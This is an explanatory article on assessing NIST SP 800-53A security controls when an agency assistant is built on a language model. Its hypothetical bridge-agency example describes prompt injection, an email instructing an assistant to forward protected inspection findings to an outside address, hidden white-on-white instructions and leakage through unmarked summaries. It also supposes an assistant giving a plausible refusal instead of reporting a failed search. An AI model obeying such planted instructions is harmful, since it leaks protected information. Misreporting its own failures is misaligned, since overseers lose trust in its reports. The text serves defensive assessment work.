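# Testing federal security controls on language models: SP 800-53A and the problem of variable outputs

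## How a federal control assessment works and where a language model enters it

NIST Special Publication 800-53A is the guide that US federal agencies follow to check whether an information system's security safeguards, called *controls*, work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, publishes it as the companion to SP 800-53, which lists the controls. Controls include technology, like a firewall rule, and things people do, like reviewing the list of user accounts every quarter. For each control, SP 800-53A gives the assessor a procedure that sets out what to establish and which documents, people and equipment can supply the evidence.

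Agencies now run language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, inside systems that these procedures cover. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, and nobody can tell from its code how it will respond to a new one. Security specialists therefore disagree about what a finding of "satisfied" means for a control that depends on a language model. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing how an assessment works on ordinary equipment and a little about how a language model produces its output.

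### From the catalog to an authorization

Before a federal system goes into operation, a senior official has to accept in writing the risk of running it. This acceptance is called the *authorization to operate*. To get it, the agency follows NIST's Risk Management Framework, a sequence of steps that starts with judging whether the harm from a breach of the system would be low, moderate or high.

Once that level is set, the agency selects controls from NIST's catalog, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). No system needs all of them. The *Full Rev5 Control Reference*, maintained by FedRAMP, the federal program for authorizing cloud services, lists 1,014 active controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a base control) in 20 families, including 131 in the access control family. NIST publishes a starting selection, or *baseline*, for each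 of the three levels, and the agency adjusts it to the system. Staff and contractors then put the controls in place and describe in the *system security plan* how the system meets each one.

The assessor's work begins only then. According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the assessor determines whether the controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A control can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them. For example, a firewall can have the right settings and run without a fault for years but still let the wrong traffic through because whoever wrote the policy forgot a case.

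Agencies differ in how they organize the work. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, an independent assessor revises the assessment plan in response to comments from the system's security officer, and the system's business owner or a representative approves it. After a kickoff meeting, the assessor carries out the procedures in the plan. At every agency, the assessment produces a report. The agency fixes some of the deficiencies listed in the report and enters the others in a *plan of action and milestones*, a dated list of known weaknesses and what the agency intends to do about them.

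After the assessment, the official who signs the authorization, not the assessor, decides whether the system may run, weighing the findings against the agency's need for it. A system can therefore go live with failed controls on record if that official accepts the consequences. *800-53a*, an unofficial online copy of the publication's text, provides for further assessments after the first authorization whenever the system, its controls or its environment change. These focus on the controls that the change may have affected.

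Both documents stand at Release 5.2.0. NIST last fully revised SP 800-53A in January 2022, as Revision 5, and patched it in November 2023 (NIST, 2022). On August 27, 2025, NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 of the catalog and the procedures together, mainly to make software updates and patches more secure and reliable, as an executive order had required. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), last updated in July 2026, still lists 5.2.0 as the latest release, and in early November 2026 NIST's page for the catalog still carried the August 2025 notice.

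### The parts of an assessment procedure

Every procedure in SP 800-53A has the same structure. The clearest official account of that structure is in a related publication, *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), which applies the federal method to contractors and other outside organizations that hold government information. Ross and Pillitteri derived their procedures from those in SP 800-53A and name the source of each.

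A procedure begins with *determination statements*, each a checkable claim about part of a control. The control on failed logins, for example, leaves four blanks for the organization to fill in: how many failed attempts it allows, over what period it counts them, what the system does when someone exceeds the limit and, if the system locks the account for a set time, how long the lock lasts. The first determination statements are that the organization has filled in those blanks, and a later one is that the system enforces the limit. Suppose an agency allows three failed attempts in fifteen minutes and locks the account for half an hour if someone exceeds that limit. The assessor can check the number in the policy, find the same number in the configuration, and type a wrong password until the account locks. NIST has divided its procedures this finely since the 2014 revision. One reason, according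 to NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2014), was to let an organization identify which part of a control is weak. Another was to suit automated tools and continuous monitoring.

After the statements come the things to look at, the *assessment objects*. Ross and Pillitteri name four kinds:

- Specifications are documents: policies, plans, design descriptions, requirements.
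- Mechanisms are the safeguards built into hardware, software or firmware.
- Activities are protective things that people do with the system, such as running a backup or watching network traffic.
- Individuals are the people who apply any of these.

The assessor has three methods for getting evidence from assessment objects. To *examine* is to read, inspect or analyze an object. To *interview* is to discuss it with the people concerned. To *test* is to exercise a mechanism or an activity under specified conditions and compare what it does with what it should do. NIST's glossary entry *Test* takes its definition from SP 800-53A and adds that the comparison supports a judgment of the control's "effectiveness over time". Each procedure lists objects under each method, and the assessor selects from them.

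Two settings determine how thorough an assessment is. *Depth* is the rigor of the work, and *coverage* is how many objects the assessor examines and which ones. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. In a basic-depth test, the assessor works from outside the mechanism, knowing what it should do but not how it does it. Focused depth adds some knowledge of its internal workings. Comprehensive depth, in the text that *800-53a* reproduces, assumes substantial knowledge of the mechanism's internal structure, and the assessor works from design documents and the implementation itself, such as its source code. Comprehensive coverage requires a large enough number of objects of each type, plus any that are especially important to the question. A basic assessment can show that a control exists and has no obvious errors, while a comprehensive one gives further grounds for believing that it works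 correctly and continues to do so.

For each determination statement, the assessor enters one of two findings. *Satisfied* means that the system has fully met the objective. *Other than satisfied* means that the assessor has found something that may need attention. Ross and Pillitteri's definition also covers cases where the assessor could not get enough information to decide. There is no third finding for a control that works most of the time, although the report can describe what went wrong and how serious it might be.

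### One procedure from start to finish: AC-4 on a mail gateway

AC-4, information flow enforcement, governs where information may travel rather than who may open it. It belongs to the moderate and high baselines. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a third-party copy of the catalog, the system must enforce approved authorizations for the flow of information within the system and between connected systems, following policies that the organization defines. NIST's discussion of the control gives firewalls and mail gateways as examples. A firewall filters packets by their headers, so it can drop outside traffic that carries a forged inside address. A mail gateway, the server that handles all of an organization's outgoing email, can filter messages by content.

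The procedure that Ross and Pillitteri derived from AC-4 covers *controlled unclassified information* (CUI), which is not secret but which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, such as tax records or the weak points of a dam. One of its two determination statements concerns the flow of CUI within the system, and the other is that "approved authorizations are enforced for controlling the flow of CUI between connected systems". The general federal procedure covers all information and begins with an additional statement, that the organization has defined its flow policies.

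Suppose an agency prohibits sending CUI to outside addresses, except to a few partners on an approved list. Its mail gateway enforces the policy by blocking any outgoing message if the text or an attachment bears the official CUI marking and the recipient is not on the list. An assessor might use the procedure as follows.

| Method | Some of the objects the procedure offers | What the assessor does |
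|---|---|---|
| Examine | Flow control policies, list of flow authorizations, configuration settings, audit records | Reads the policy, finds the matching rule in the gateway's settings, compares the approved list with the one in the gateway, looks through the log of blocked messages |
| Interview | System administrators, security architects, developers | Asks who can change the rule, who approves additions to the list, and whether any mail leaves by another route |
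| Test | Mechanisms that implement the flow policy | Sends messages through the gateway and compares the result with the rule |

The assessor emails a marked document to an outside mailbox and expects the gateway to block it and log the attempt. An unmarked document sent to the same mailbox should arrive, and so should a marked document sent to a partner on the list. The assessor then puts the marked document in a compressed archive and sends it to the outside mailbox. If the first three messages are handled as expected but the archive gets through, the finding on flow between connected systems is "other than satisfied", and the assessor records in the report which part failed and what could leak as a result.

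*SP 800-53A* allows the system's owner to act on a recommendation before the report is final, but the assessor must then reassess the changed control. Here, the administrator switches on archive scanning, the assessor resends the message, the gateway blocks it, and the finding becomes "satisfied".

Independent laboratories test many commercial products, and an organization can use their results as evidence in an assessment. Ross and Pillitteri point out that one product may run in hundreds of thousands of systems, so a laboratory has good reason to test it in greater depth than any single assessor could.

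### How a language model produces its output

A language model works on *tokens*, which are pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a number that expresses how well that token would continue the text. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

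Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to it, and $T$ is a setting called the *temperature*. The program that runs the model then picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*. It adds the token to the sequence and repeats the computation for the next one, until the model produces a token that marks the end.

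To see what temperature does, suppose only two tokens have any real chance of coming next, "No" with a score of 3 and "Yes" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model assigns about 88% to "No" and 12% to "Yes". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the split to about 98% and 2%, while raising it to 2 changes it to about 73% and 27%. At a temperature of zero, the program by convention skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, though this setting alone does not guarantee the same output on every run.

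A reply of a few hundred tokens involves a few hundred such choices, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for all the later ones. One different word near the beginning can change the answer, or the action if the model can take actions.

The scores come from the model's *weights*, many billions of numbers that its developer sets by training the model on a large amount of text and then on examples of the desired behavior. The program that does the arithmetic is ordinary software and fairly short, and no line in it corresponds to a rule such as "do not send tax records to strangers". If the model follows such a rule, it does so because of its weights and the text in its input.

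### Instructions, data and tools in one input

That input is a single sequence of tokens containing everything the model is given for the task. It begins with the operator's standing instructions, the *system prompt*, where an agency might describe the assistant's duties and limits. The user's request follows, and then any material the task brings in, such as a file, a web page or an email. Developers separate these parts with special markers and train their models to give the operator's instructions priority over text in a document. This training makes a model much more likely to keep to that priority, but a sentence in an email can still affect the output because it enters the same computation as everything else. A mail gateway, by contrast, treats the whole body of a message as data, so no wording in it can change the filter rule.

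A model only produces text. It acts through *tools*, which are functions that a developer makes available to it, such as searching a folder or sending an email. The system prompt or a similar block of text describes these tools. To use one, the model writes a *tool call*, a short text in a fixed format that gives the function's name and details such as an email's recipient, subject and body. Ordinary software recognizes the format, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input for its next step. The model's output therefore determines what an email says and who receives it, even though ordinary software sends it.

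*Prompt injection* exploits this arrangement. An attacker puts instructions into content that the model will read, to make it act against its user or operator. The attacker needs no password and no flaw in the surrounding software. An email can be enough if it contains a line that resembles a legitimate request, or one that a human reader would not see because it is white text on a white background. The model follows such a line only some of the time. Terminology in this area is still changing, and NIST is revising its own. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), its draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, is open for comment until December 18, 2026, and is meant to give later standards on assessing such systems a common language.

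### The agency assistant

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a federal agency gives its staff an assistant built on a language model. The assistant has separate tools for searching the agency's files, reading the user's mail and sending mail. Under the agency's rules, controlled unclassified information must not go to outside addresses. The agency's mail gateway already enforces this rule, though this example leaves out the list of partners. The system prompt states the rule in one sentence.

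Suppose the agency inspects bridges, and an engineer asks the assistant to go through the week's mail about one of them and send the repair contractor whatever the contractor still needs. The assistant searches the files and finds an inspection report, marked as CUI, that describes where the bridge is most vulnerable. If the assistant attaches the report, the gateway detects the marking and blocks the message. But the assistant can also write a summary in its own words that includes the vulnerable points and has no marking. The gateway's rule does not apply to that message, so whether the information leaves the agency depends on what the model wrote and to whom it addressed the message.

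Nobody in this version means any harm, but in another, the week's mail includes a message from a stranger with an instruction for any assistant that processes the mailbox to forward the latest inspection findings to an address for "archiving". The engineer never sees the instruction. The model receives it in the same sequence of tokens as the engineer's request and the agency's rule, and has a tool that can forward the findings.

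AC-4 applies to this system as to any other at the moderate or high level, and its determination statements do not change. The assessor can sort the new parts into the existing kinds of object. The system prompt, like the security plan, is a specification. The model, its tools and the software that connects them are mechanisms. If someone at the agency reviews the assistant's outgoing mail each week, that review is an activity, and the reviewer and the developers are people to interview. The gateway is probably a *common control*, one that many systems in the agency share. As *800-53a* describes, the agency assesses such a control once, separately, and the assessor of each system that relies on it verifies only that the system actually uses it. Here, the assessor would check that the assistant's mail goes out through the gateway.

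## The case that the procedures presume reproducible software

The assessor of the bridge agency's assistant can sort its parts into NIST's categories and still not know what a test of them would establish. Some specialists attribute this to the procedures, which they say suit equipment like the mail gateway. The gateway treats the same message the same way every time, and its settings show why. A language model's responses to the same input can vary, and its settings don't explain them, so a finding about it may mean less than it appears to.

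In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) make the complaint in general terms. They work at the US Defense Department's AI office and at two nonprofit research contractors, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They describe many traditional testing, safety and cybersecurity processes as "originally developed around deterministic software or hardware systems" and argue that these can fall short for AI. They add that staff used to validating conventional software may be unprepared for systems that are variable, brittle and opaque.

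They propose a way to organize evidence about military AI, from logistics software to autonomous vehicles, and do not report on control assessments of their own. Their complaint is about cybersecurity processes in general, not SP 800-53A specifically, so whether it holds for control assessment depends on what NIST wrote.

### Deterministic and predictable

A mechanism is *deterministic* if it gives the same output whenever the input and its internal state are the same. The word does not appear in the parts of the 2014 revision of SP 800-53A where NIST explains its method: the foreword, the first two chapters, the definitions of examine, interview and test, and the appendix on penetration testing, in which testers imitate an attacker. Those parts also do not explicitly require a mechanism to behave identically on every trial. The claim that the procedures presume such behavior is therefore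 an inference from how they work. *800-53a*, which follows the current revision, defines examine, interview and test in nearly the same way.

NIST comes closest to stating the assumption in its list of purposes, the first of which is to enable "more consistent, comparable, and repeatable assessments" with "reproducible results". NIST (2021) again called the methodology repeatable when it announced the draft of the current revision. The 2014 text also mentions *reciprocity*, which means that one organization accepts another's results instead of repeating the work. Reciprocity makes sense only if a second assessor following the same procedure would reach the same finding. For a gateway, that depends mostly on the assessors' discipline, but two careful assessors of a language model can send the same request, get different responses and enter opposite findings without either making a mistake.

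The complaint about deterministic software tends to conflate determinism with predictability. A mechanism is *predictable* if it behaves on untested inputs as the tested ones would lead an assessor to expect. A random password generator is predictable but not deterministic. It produces a different password each time, yet a few lines of its code show that every password will have sixteen characters. A cryptographic hash function, which computes a short fingerprint from a file, is deterministic because the same file always gives the same fingerprint, but it is not predictable because changing one letter gives an unrelated one.

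Assessors have no trouble with a password generator, so randomness alone does not defeat an assessment. A language model is harder to assess because its responses vary and nobody can say in advance what limits they will stay within. The case against the procedures is much stronger if it rests on both properties, which affect the three assessment methods to different degrees.

### Test: an expected result and a single trial

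A test compares actual with expected behavior, so the assessor has to settle the expected result before the trial. In a note to the definition, NIST explains that testing typically determines whether mechanisms or activities meet "a set of predefined specifications". NIST is more explicit in its guidance on *assessment cases*, which break the procedures into concrete steps, with at least one for each determination statement. Each step applies a method to particular objects at a stated depth and coverage, and specifies the information that the assessor should obtain.

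The expected result for the gateway is easy to specify: it should block the message and log the attempt. The expected result for the assistant is harder to specify. When the engineer asks it to send the repair contractor whatever the contractor still needs, its message should include the useful information but omit anything about where the bridge is most vulnerable. Suppose the assistant writes that the crew should bring extra supports for the east bearings. One assessor may read this as an ordinary work instruction, and another as a disclosure of the weak point. Assessors could therefore disagree about the result even if the assistant wrote the same sentence on every run.

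An assessor can avoid this by testing a cruder request, such as one to send the marked report to a stranger, which the model should always refuse. The expected result is then clear, but the test no longer covers the requests most likely to cause a leak.

In another note, NIST gives examples of what the coverage of a test can include. For hardware, these are the range of inputs, the number of components and the range of environmental factors. For software, they are the number of test cases and the number of modules. NIST does not mention how many times the assessor runs the same case. This omission is reasonable if a second run cannot come out differently from the first, and it is probably the best textual evidence that NIST had repeatable software in mind. However, the list only gives examples, and nothing in the note prevents an assessor from repeating a case.

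Critics can also point to NIST's guidance on penetration testing, which lists "a verifiable and reproducible log" of everything the testers did among the marks of an effective test. With an ordinary flaw, a second tester who repeats the logged steps gets in the same way. But the assistant may ignore the malicious email when a second tester plants it in the same mailbox. The agency then has an accurate record of an attack that it cannot reliably repeat. If somebody changed the system between the two attempts, the agency also cannot tell whether the change stopped the attack.

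But NIST's requirement applies to the log and not to the outcome, and elsewhere in the same appendix NIST expects rather little reproducibility. It describes a penetration test as the results of particular assessors at a particular time. It recommends using such tests to find weaknesses and gauge how hard an attacker would have to work, not to verify security features. This may be the part of SP 800-53A that adapts most easily to a language model. Kapusta and colleagues worry instead that a penetration testing team may stick to familiar application flaws and never look at how slightly altered input could make the model fail.

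### Examine: settings, source code and weights

A test covers only the inputs the assessor tried. To draw conclusions about other inputs, the assessor needs to know how the mechanism works, and in SP 800-53A this knowledge comes largely from the examine method. Comprehensive depth, which gives the assessor access to the implementation, is supposed to support the conclusion that a control operates as intended "on an ongoing and consistent basis" (2014 revision).

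The gateway shows why reading the implementation can support such a broad conclusion. Its two conditions, the CUI marking and the approved list, give four combinations, and it blocks only one. The code treats all messages within a combination alike, so an assessor who has read it can test one message of each type and draw conclusions about millions not yet sent. The compressed archive in the earlier example got through because archive scanning was off and the gateway could not detect a marking inside it. An assessor could have learned this from the settings without sending anything.

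NIST states the underlying reasoning in its catalog, under enhancement SA-8(7), reduced complexity. It says that a small and simple design is "more understandable, more analyzable, and less prone to error" and is essential to successful security analysis.

Parts of the assistant meet this standard. An assessor can read the system prompt, which is a page of English, and can read the software that connects the model to its tools to learn whether it checks an email's recipient before sending. But the program that runs the model would be the same if the model had learned to publish every document it found, because what a model learns is stored in its weights. Some developers publish their models' weights, but having them would not help the assessor much. Researchers have methods for studying what happens inside a model, but none yet turns billions of weights into a rule that an assessor could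 compare with a flow control policy.

The assessor therefore has no equivalent of the gateway's four combinations. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs that are 1,000 tokens long is

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

and nobody knows how to sort these inputs into a manageable number of groups that the model will treat alike. Two emails that look equivalent to an assessor may lead to different actions. Kapusta and colleagues warn that small changes to a model's input may cause chaotic changes in its output, and that no formal theory typically exists to guarantee its behavior.

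They also contrast AI with deterministic software on the grounds that nobody can test an AI model exhaustively or easily reason about its correctness. Only the second point distinguishes the two. Nobody can test the gateway exhaustively either, because it accepts more possible messages than anyone could ever send. A few trials of the gateway are informative because an assessor can infer from its code how it handles the other messages.

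Few assessors read the source code of a commercial gateway, which the vendor may not release. They rely on its documentation, its settings and the results of independent laboratories, so comparing the assistant with a fully inspected gateway means comparing it with an ideal. Still, somebody at the vendor or the laboratory could inspect the gateway's rule, and the assessor depends on that person's work. Nobody knows how to do the corresponding inspection for the assistant's decision about an email.

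### Interview: who can explain the decision

If an assessor cannot understand a mechanism from its documents and code, they can ask the people who run it. A gateway's administrator, for example, can explain what each rule is for and who may change it. If the assessor asks why the gateway blocked a particular message, the administrator can look up the log entry and identify the rule that blocked it.

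The developer of the assistant can answer many similar questions, such as which tools the model has, why the system prompt is worded as it is, and what went wrong in early trials. But if the assistant refused a request on Monday and carried out the same request on Tuesday, the developer could explain that sampling makes such differences possible and guess about the wording, but could not identify a rule that explains both responses. The engineers who trained the model, who work for another company, could not identify one either.

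If the assessor asked the assistant to explain the refusal, it would generate a fluent explanation by the same process that produced the refusal, and the explanation might differ the next time. The assessor would have to treat the explanation as more output to assess rather than as testimony from someone who knows how the mechanism works.

The textual case is weak here, however. Ross and Pillitteri give all three methods the same aims of improving understanding, clarifying and obtaining evidence, and an interview can serve those aims even if nobody can explain a particular decision. A developer who describes how the assistant leaked a file during a trial gives the assessor useful evidence. A critic can say at most that interviews about ordinary mechanisms usually lead to someone who knows the rule, and that an assessor used to this may mistake a developer's confidence in the assistant for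 the same kind of knowledge.

### The assumption in individual controls

Some controls in the catalog come closer to stating the assumption than the general method does. One requires an organization to verify that its system "behaves in a predictable and documented manner when invalid inputs are received", according to *SI-10(3) Predictable Behavior*, a third-party copy of the control on myctrl.tools. According to the accompanying discussion, an organization can achieve this by specifying responses that return the system to a known state without harmful side effects.

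For conventional software, an assessor can apply this almost literally. Under *The Mainframe Product must behave in a predictable and documented manner*, a rule from a machine-readable security checklist, suitable responses to invalid input include rejecting it, creating an audit record and notifying the appropriate staff. An assessor can enter letters in a date field and see whether the product responds in these ways.

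The first difficulty with the assistant is defining an invalid input. The software around the model can reject a damaged file or an overlong message. But the stranger's email asking for the inspection findings to be forwarded is a valid email, in correct English and of normal length. It is dangerous because of its effect on the model, which no format check would reveal. The model also has no known state to return to, because it responds to a strange input with more text, which may include a tool call.

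SA-11(1) covers developers' use of static code analysis, in which a tool reads a program without running it and flags common mistakes, such as a password written into the code. Analyzing the assistant this way might usefully reveal that its mail tool accepts any recipient address without a check. It would find nothing in the weights, because they contain no program statements.

The catalog also recognizes methods other than code reading. The discussion of this enhancement's parent control, in csf.tools' *SA-11*, mentions penetration testing, dynamic analysis (studying a program while it runs) and fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of odd or random inputs). Developers could fuzz the assistant, but fuzzing works best when failure is easy to recognize, as when a program crashes. An assistant that reveals the bridge's weak point in a polite summary shows no outward sign of failure, so someone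 still has to read the summary and judge it.

SA-17(3), formal correspondence, is the strongest example. Its text, as reproduced in SPARTA, a collection of space security guidance from the Aerospace Corporation, requires the developer to write a formal specification of the interfaces to the security-relevant hardware, software and firmware, and to show "via proof to the extent feasible" that it agrees with a formal model of the security policy. The developer must also show that the specification accurately describes what was built. One could write such a specification for the gateway's two-condition rule, and another for the assistant's mail tool, covering the fields it accepts and the errors it returns. But the agency's policy also forbids a summary from revealing where a bridge is vulnerable, and "revealing" has no formal definition. Even with a definition, the developer would have to show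 that the weights conform to it for every input.

These three enhancements are better evidence of what NIST regards as strong assurance than of what a typical assessor does. NIST's baselines include none of them, so an assessor encounters them only where an agency or a program such as FedRAMP has added them. Most commercial software could not meet SA-17(3) either.

NIST's IR 8011 series turns determination statements into *defect checks* that software can run. NIST classes these checks as a use of the test method and says they compare a desired state or behavior with the actual one. They suit configuration settings particularly well. For example, a tool can confirm every night that the gateway's rule is on and that its approved list matches the official copy.

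The same tool could confirm that the assistant runs the approved version of the model with the approved system prompt, and that its mail goes out through the gateway. These checks would catch unauthorized changes, which are a real risk. But the assistant could still email a summary of the inspection report to a stranger while every setting was correct. The gateway's settings largely determine its behavior, so checking them is an easy substitute for testing the behavior itself, but this does not hold for the model. NIST's wording also allows checks of behavior, but for those an assessor would again need an expected result and would have to decide how many trials to run.

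### One refusal and a finding of "satisfied"

Suppose the assessor logs in to the assistant as an engineer and asks it to send the marked inspection report to an outside mailbox. The assistant declines and mentions the agency's rule, and nothing arrives in the mailbox. The assessor had decided beforehand that the assistant should refuse, so the statement on flow between connected systems gets a finding of "satisfied". A conscientious assessor would do more than this, and NIST's procedures allow for it. But this trial fits the definition of a test, and an assessor can learn a good deal about the gateway from a trial of the same form.

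| What changes after the first trial | The gateway, having blocked one marked report | The assistant, having refused one request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the assessor repeats the trial | Blocks the report again | May refuse or comply |
| The wording of the request | Still blocks the report, since its rule ignores the wording | May comply if the request mentions a deadline or a supervisor's approval |
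| The other material present | Still blocks the report, whatever else the message contains | May act on an instruction hidden in an email it reads |
| The form of the information | Lets an unmarked summary through every time | May write the summary or decline to |

The gateway does badly in the last row, but the assessor can foresee and report this, so the agency can train its staff or add another safeguard. The assistant might do better there on some days, but the assessor cannot tell the agency when to rely on it.

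The first uncertainty is easy to underestimate. An assistant that complied with this exact request one time in twenty would pass a single trial 95% of the time. If staff made such a request daily and the gateway did not stop the output, the assistant would send out a protected report about once every three weeks.

The assessor also does not know why the assistant refused. It may have followed the sentence in the system prompt. It may have a general tendency to refuse to send files to strangers, in which case it might treat a familiar contractor differently. Or the search tool may have failed to find the report, and the assistant may have produced a plausible refusal instead of reporting the failure. The assessor could check the tool's log for a failed search, but the log would not distinguish between the first two explanations. That distinction matters because the statement under assessment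 is about enforcing the agency's authorizations, not about caution in general.

Retesting after a fix has the same problem. Suppose the assistant had sent a revealing summary in the first trial, and the assessor had entered "other than satisfied". The developer adds a firmer sentence to the system prompt, the assessor repeats the request, the assistant refuses, and the finding changes to "satisfied". The same sequence worked for the compressed archive, where the administrator had changed the setting that caused the failure and the gateway's response to the same message showed that the change was effective. But if the assistant complied only one time in twenty to begin with, it would most likely have refused on the second attempt even if the developer had changed nothing.

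An assessor could describe these uncertainties in the report, and NIST wants officials to look beyond the bare finding. It warns at the start of its announcement of the draft revision that control assessments are not about "simple pass/fail results". But *800-53a* also acknowledges that assessments have traditionally gone control by control and ended in a pass or a fail. An official who reads only the findings will see "satisfied" for both the gateway and the assistant, and won't know that the gateway's finding covers messages nobody has sent yet while the assistant's covers a single reply.

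## The reply that the procedures are already flexible enough

The assessor who entered "satisfied" after a single refusal could have sent the request two hundred times, varied the wording, planted malicious emails in the mailbox and described the results in the report. Defenders of the existing procedures say that a competent assessor does this with any unfamiliar mechanism, and that SP 800-53A allows all of it. On this view, the example shows careless testing, which a new standard would not fix.

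NIST did not write its guidance with language models in mind, so the defense relies mostly on what NIST says about assessments in general. The Defense Department comes closest to stating this position directly in a 2025 guide, where it says that the ordinary federal process applies to AI systems, with adjustments.

### What an assessor may change

When NIST released the current revision, it described the procedures as flexible and as a starting point. ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, which reprints the executive summary, adds that organizations may *tailor* a procedure, or fit it to the system at hand, at their discretion. They use their own risk assessments to decide how extensive and rigorous the assessment should be.

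In the 2014 revision, NIST calls the methods and objects in each procedure "potential" ones, and an assessor may sometimes use a method that the procedure does not list. NIST judges the quality of the results by "the soundness of the rationale provided", not by which methods the assessor picked. In one example, for IA-2, the control on identifying users, an assessor of a Unix system might add a check of a particular file because a wrong entry there lets people in without authentication. Defenders would say that placing a malicious email in the assistant's mailbox is the same sort of addition, a check that makes sense for one kind of technology.

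If the catalog does not adequately cover a requirement, the assessor can write a new procedure. The bridge agency could adopt its own rule that the assistant must not act on instructions in incoming mail, and its assessor could write determination statements for that rule. The assessor can also use earlier test results if it is clear what was tested, when and how, so the agency might be able to use results from the model's developer.

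Under a tailored plan for AC-4, the assessor might read the system prompt, the code of the mail tool and a month of outgoing messages, and ask the developers about every leak they saw in trials. The assessor and two of the agency's engineers would then write twenty realistic requests and a page of criteria for what counts as revealing a bridge's weak point. The assistant would receive each request ten times, five of those times with a malicious email in the mailbox, and two people would read every message it sent. The written criteria would reduce the disagreement over expected results, and NIST's rules permit every step.

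A test also doesn't have to end in a yes or a no. NIST says that testing typically checks predefined specifications, but that assessors can also test for characteristics that have no such specification, as penetration testers do when they report how much effort they needed to get in.

The assessor can also consider a group of controls that together provide what *800-53a* calls a *capability*, such as keeping protected information inside the agency. *800-53a* notes that the capability may remain intact when one control fails. For the bridge agency, the group might consist of the assistant, the gateway and the weekly review of outgoing mail. It would then matter less if the assistant sometimes attached a marked report, because the gateway would catch it. But an unmarked summary would still get past the gateway, and the weekly review would find it only after it had left the agency.

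These points make it hard to argue that SP 800-53A prevents a good test of a language model. But an ordinary assessor who follows it, with two weeks to cover several hundred controls, may still not carry one out.

### People never repeat themselves exactly

Federal assessors have always tested things that vary from one occasion to the next. Assessment objects include activities, such as Ross and Pillitteri's example of exercising an incident response plan.

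Suppose an assessor simulates a break-in to a server at the bridge agency on a Friday afternoon. The analyst on duty notices the alert after ten minutes, phones someone who no longer works there, then finds the right person and disconnects the server from the network within the hour. A month later, the assessor repeats the exercise with a different analyst on duty. Half the team is on leave, and the rest remember the first exercise. No one expects the results to match or concludes from the difference that incident response cannot be assessed.

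The comparison also helps answer the complaint that nobody can read a model's weights. NIST expects source code only for mechanisms. For an activity, it asks for a description of the process and of how the activity fits into the operating environment, and it has never asked for an account of an analyst's thinking. The test method therefore already covers objects whose inner workings assessors cannot inspect.

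NIST's statements about people's work are no more lenient than its statements about machines. One of Ross and Pillitteri's determination statements is that the organization creates accounts in accordance with its policy and procedures, with no qualifier such as "usually". An agency that created four hundred accounts last year has probably made a mistake with one or two. Assessors who find an account without a signed approval routinely decide whether it was a slip or a sign that the process is broken.

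These points refute the broad claim that the procedures assume deterministic objects. NIST applies the test method to activities as well as mechanisms, and activities are not deterministic.

The narrower claim about predictability is easier to defend. An analyst who refuses on Monday to mail an inspection report to a stranger will almost certainly refuse on Tuesday, and can say why. People do fall for fraudulent emails, but assessors know roughly which ones and under what pressure, because they have spent their lives among people. They have no comparable experience with language models, and what they learn about one version may not hold for the next. Some of the model's failures also have no human counterpart. For example, a model can follow instructions written in white text on a white background, which an analyst would never see.

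People also differ from one another in a way that copies of a model do not. If a fraudulent email reaches twenty analysts, one may become suspicious and warn the others. If it reaches twenty mailboxes handled by the assistant, the same weights process it each time, so if it works on one, it will probably work on the others at a similar rate. The other mailboxes get no warning unless the agency has built an alarm.

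The bridge agency trains its staff not to send marked documents to outsiders, but it also bought a mail gateway because it expected some of them to make mistakes, and it relies on the gateway for AC-4. If an assessor treats the assistant like a member of staff, the agency should presumably rely on the assistant no more than it relies on staff. The analogy is therefore a good argument for using the existing methods on the assistant, but a much weaker one for a finding of "satisfied" when only the assistant's judgment enforces the rule.

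### Software that varies with timing and load

Conventional software is less regular than the comparison with the gateway suggested. If two servers share the count for the control that limits failed logins to three, an attacker who sends ten guesses at once may get more than three checked, because each server can read the count before the other updates it. An assessor who types one wrong password at a time will see the account lock correctly on every trial. Similarly, a gateway that stops scanning large archives when it is busy may let a file through at nine in the morning and block it at midnight.

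Defenders can fairly say that assessors have handled such faults for decades without a rule on how many times to run a test, but a programmer can find the cause of this kind of fault. The developer of the login software can then make reading and updating the count a single step, and explain why extra guesses no longer get through. The assessor can check that explanation against the code, so a short retest is enough. The assistant's developer has no such explanation to offer after changing the system prompt, so only more trials can show whether the change worked.

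### What NIST means by a sample

For comprehensive coverage, NIST asks for a "sufficiently large sample" of assessment objects, counted "by type and number within type". Defenders can read this as an instruction to collect enough trials for a sound statistical conclusion, but the definition does not refer to repeated trials of one object or to a model's random choice of tokens. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* confirms that moving up to a sufficiently large sample means including more assessment objects.

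The idea works well for laptops. Suppose the agency has six hundred, and each must lock its screen after fifteen minutes. For basic coverage, the assessor might check a representative sample of twenty. Focused coverage would add a few especially important laptops, such as those holding bridge inspection data, and comprehensive coverage would require a still larger sample. The purpose is to find out whether the unchecked laptops are like the checked ones.

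But the agency has only one assistant, so an assessor who tests it once has covered every object of that type, and sending it the same request two hundred times adds no more. Defenders of the procedures can reasonably answer that test cases also count toward coverage for software and that each repetition is another case, but this doesn't establish how many cases are enough.

The appendix that defines the three methods in NIST's 2014 revision gives no sample size, confidence level (how often a procedure for estimating a rate would produce a range containing the true rate) or tolerable failure rate. The organization decides what to test and how much, after conferring with its assessors and considering its resources and the importance of the assessment. The passages on coverage in *800-53a*, which follows the current revision, use the same phrase and also give no figures.

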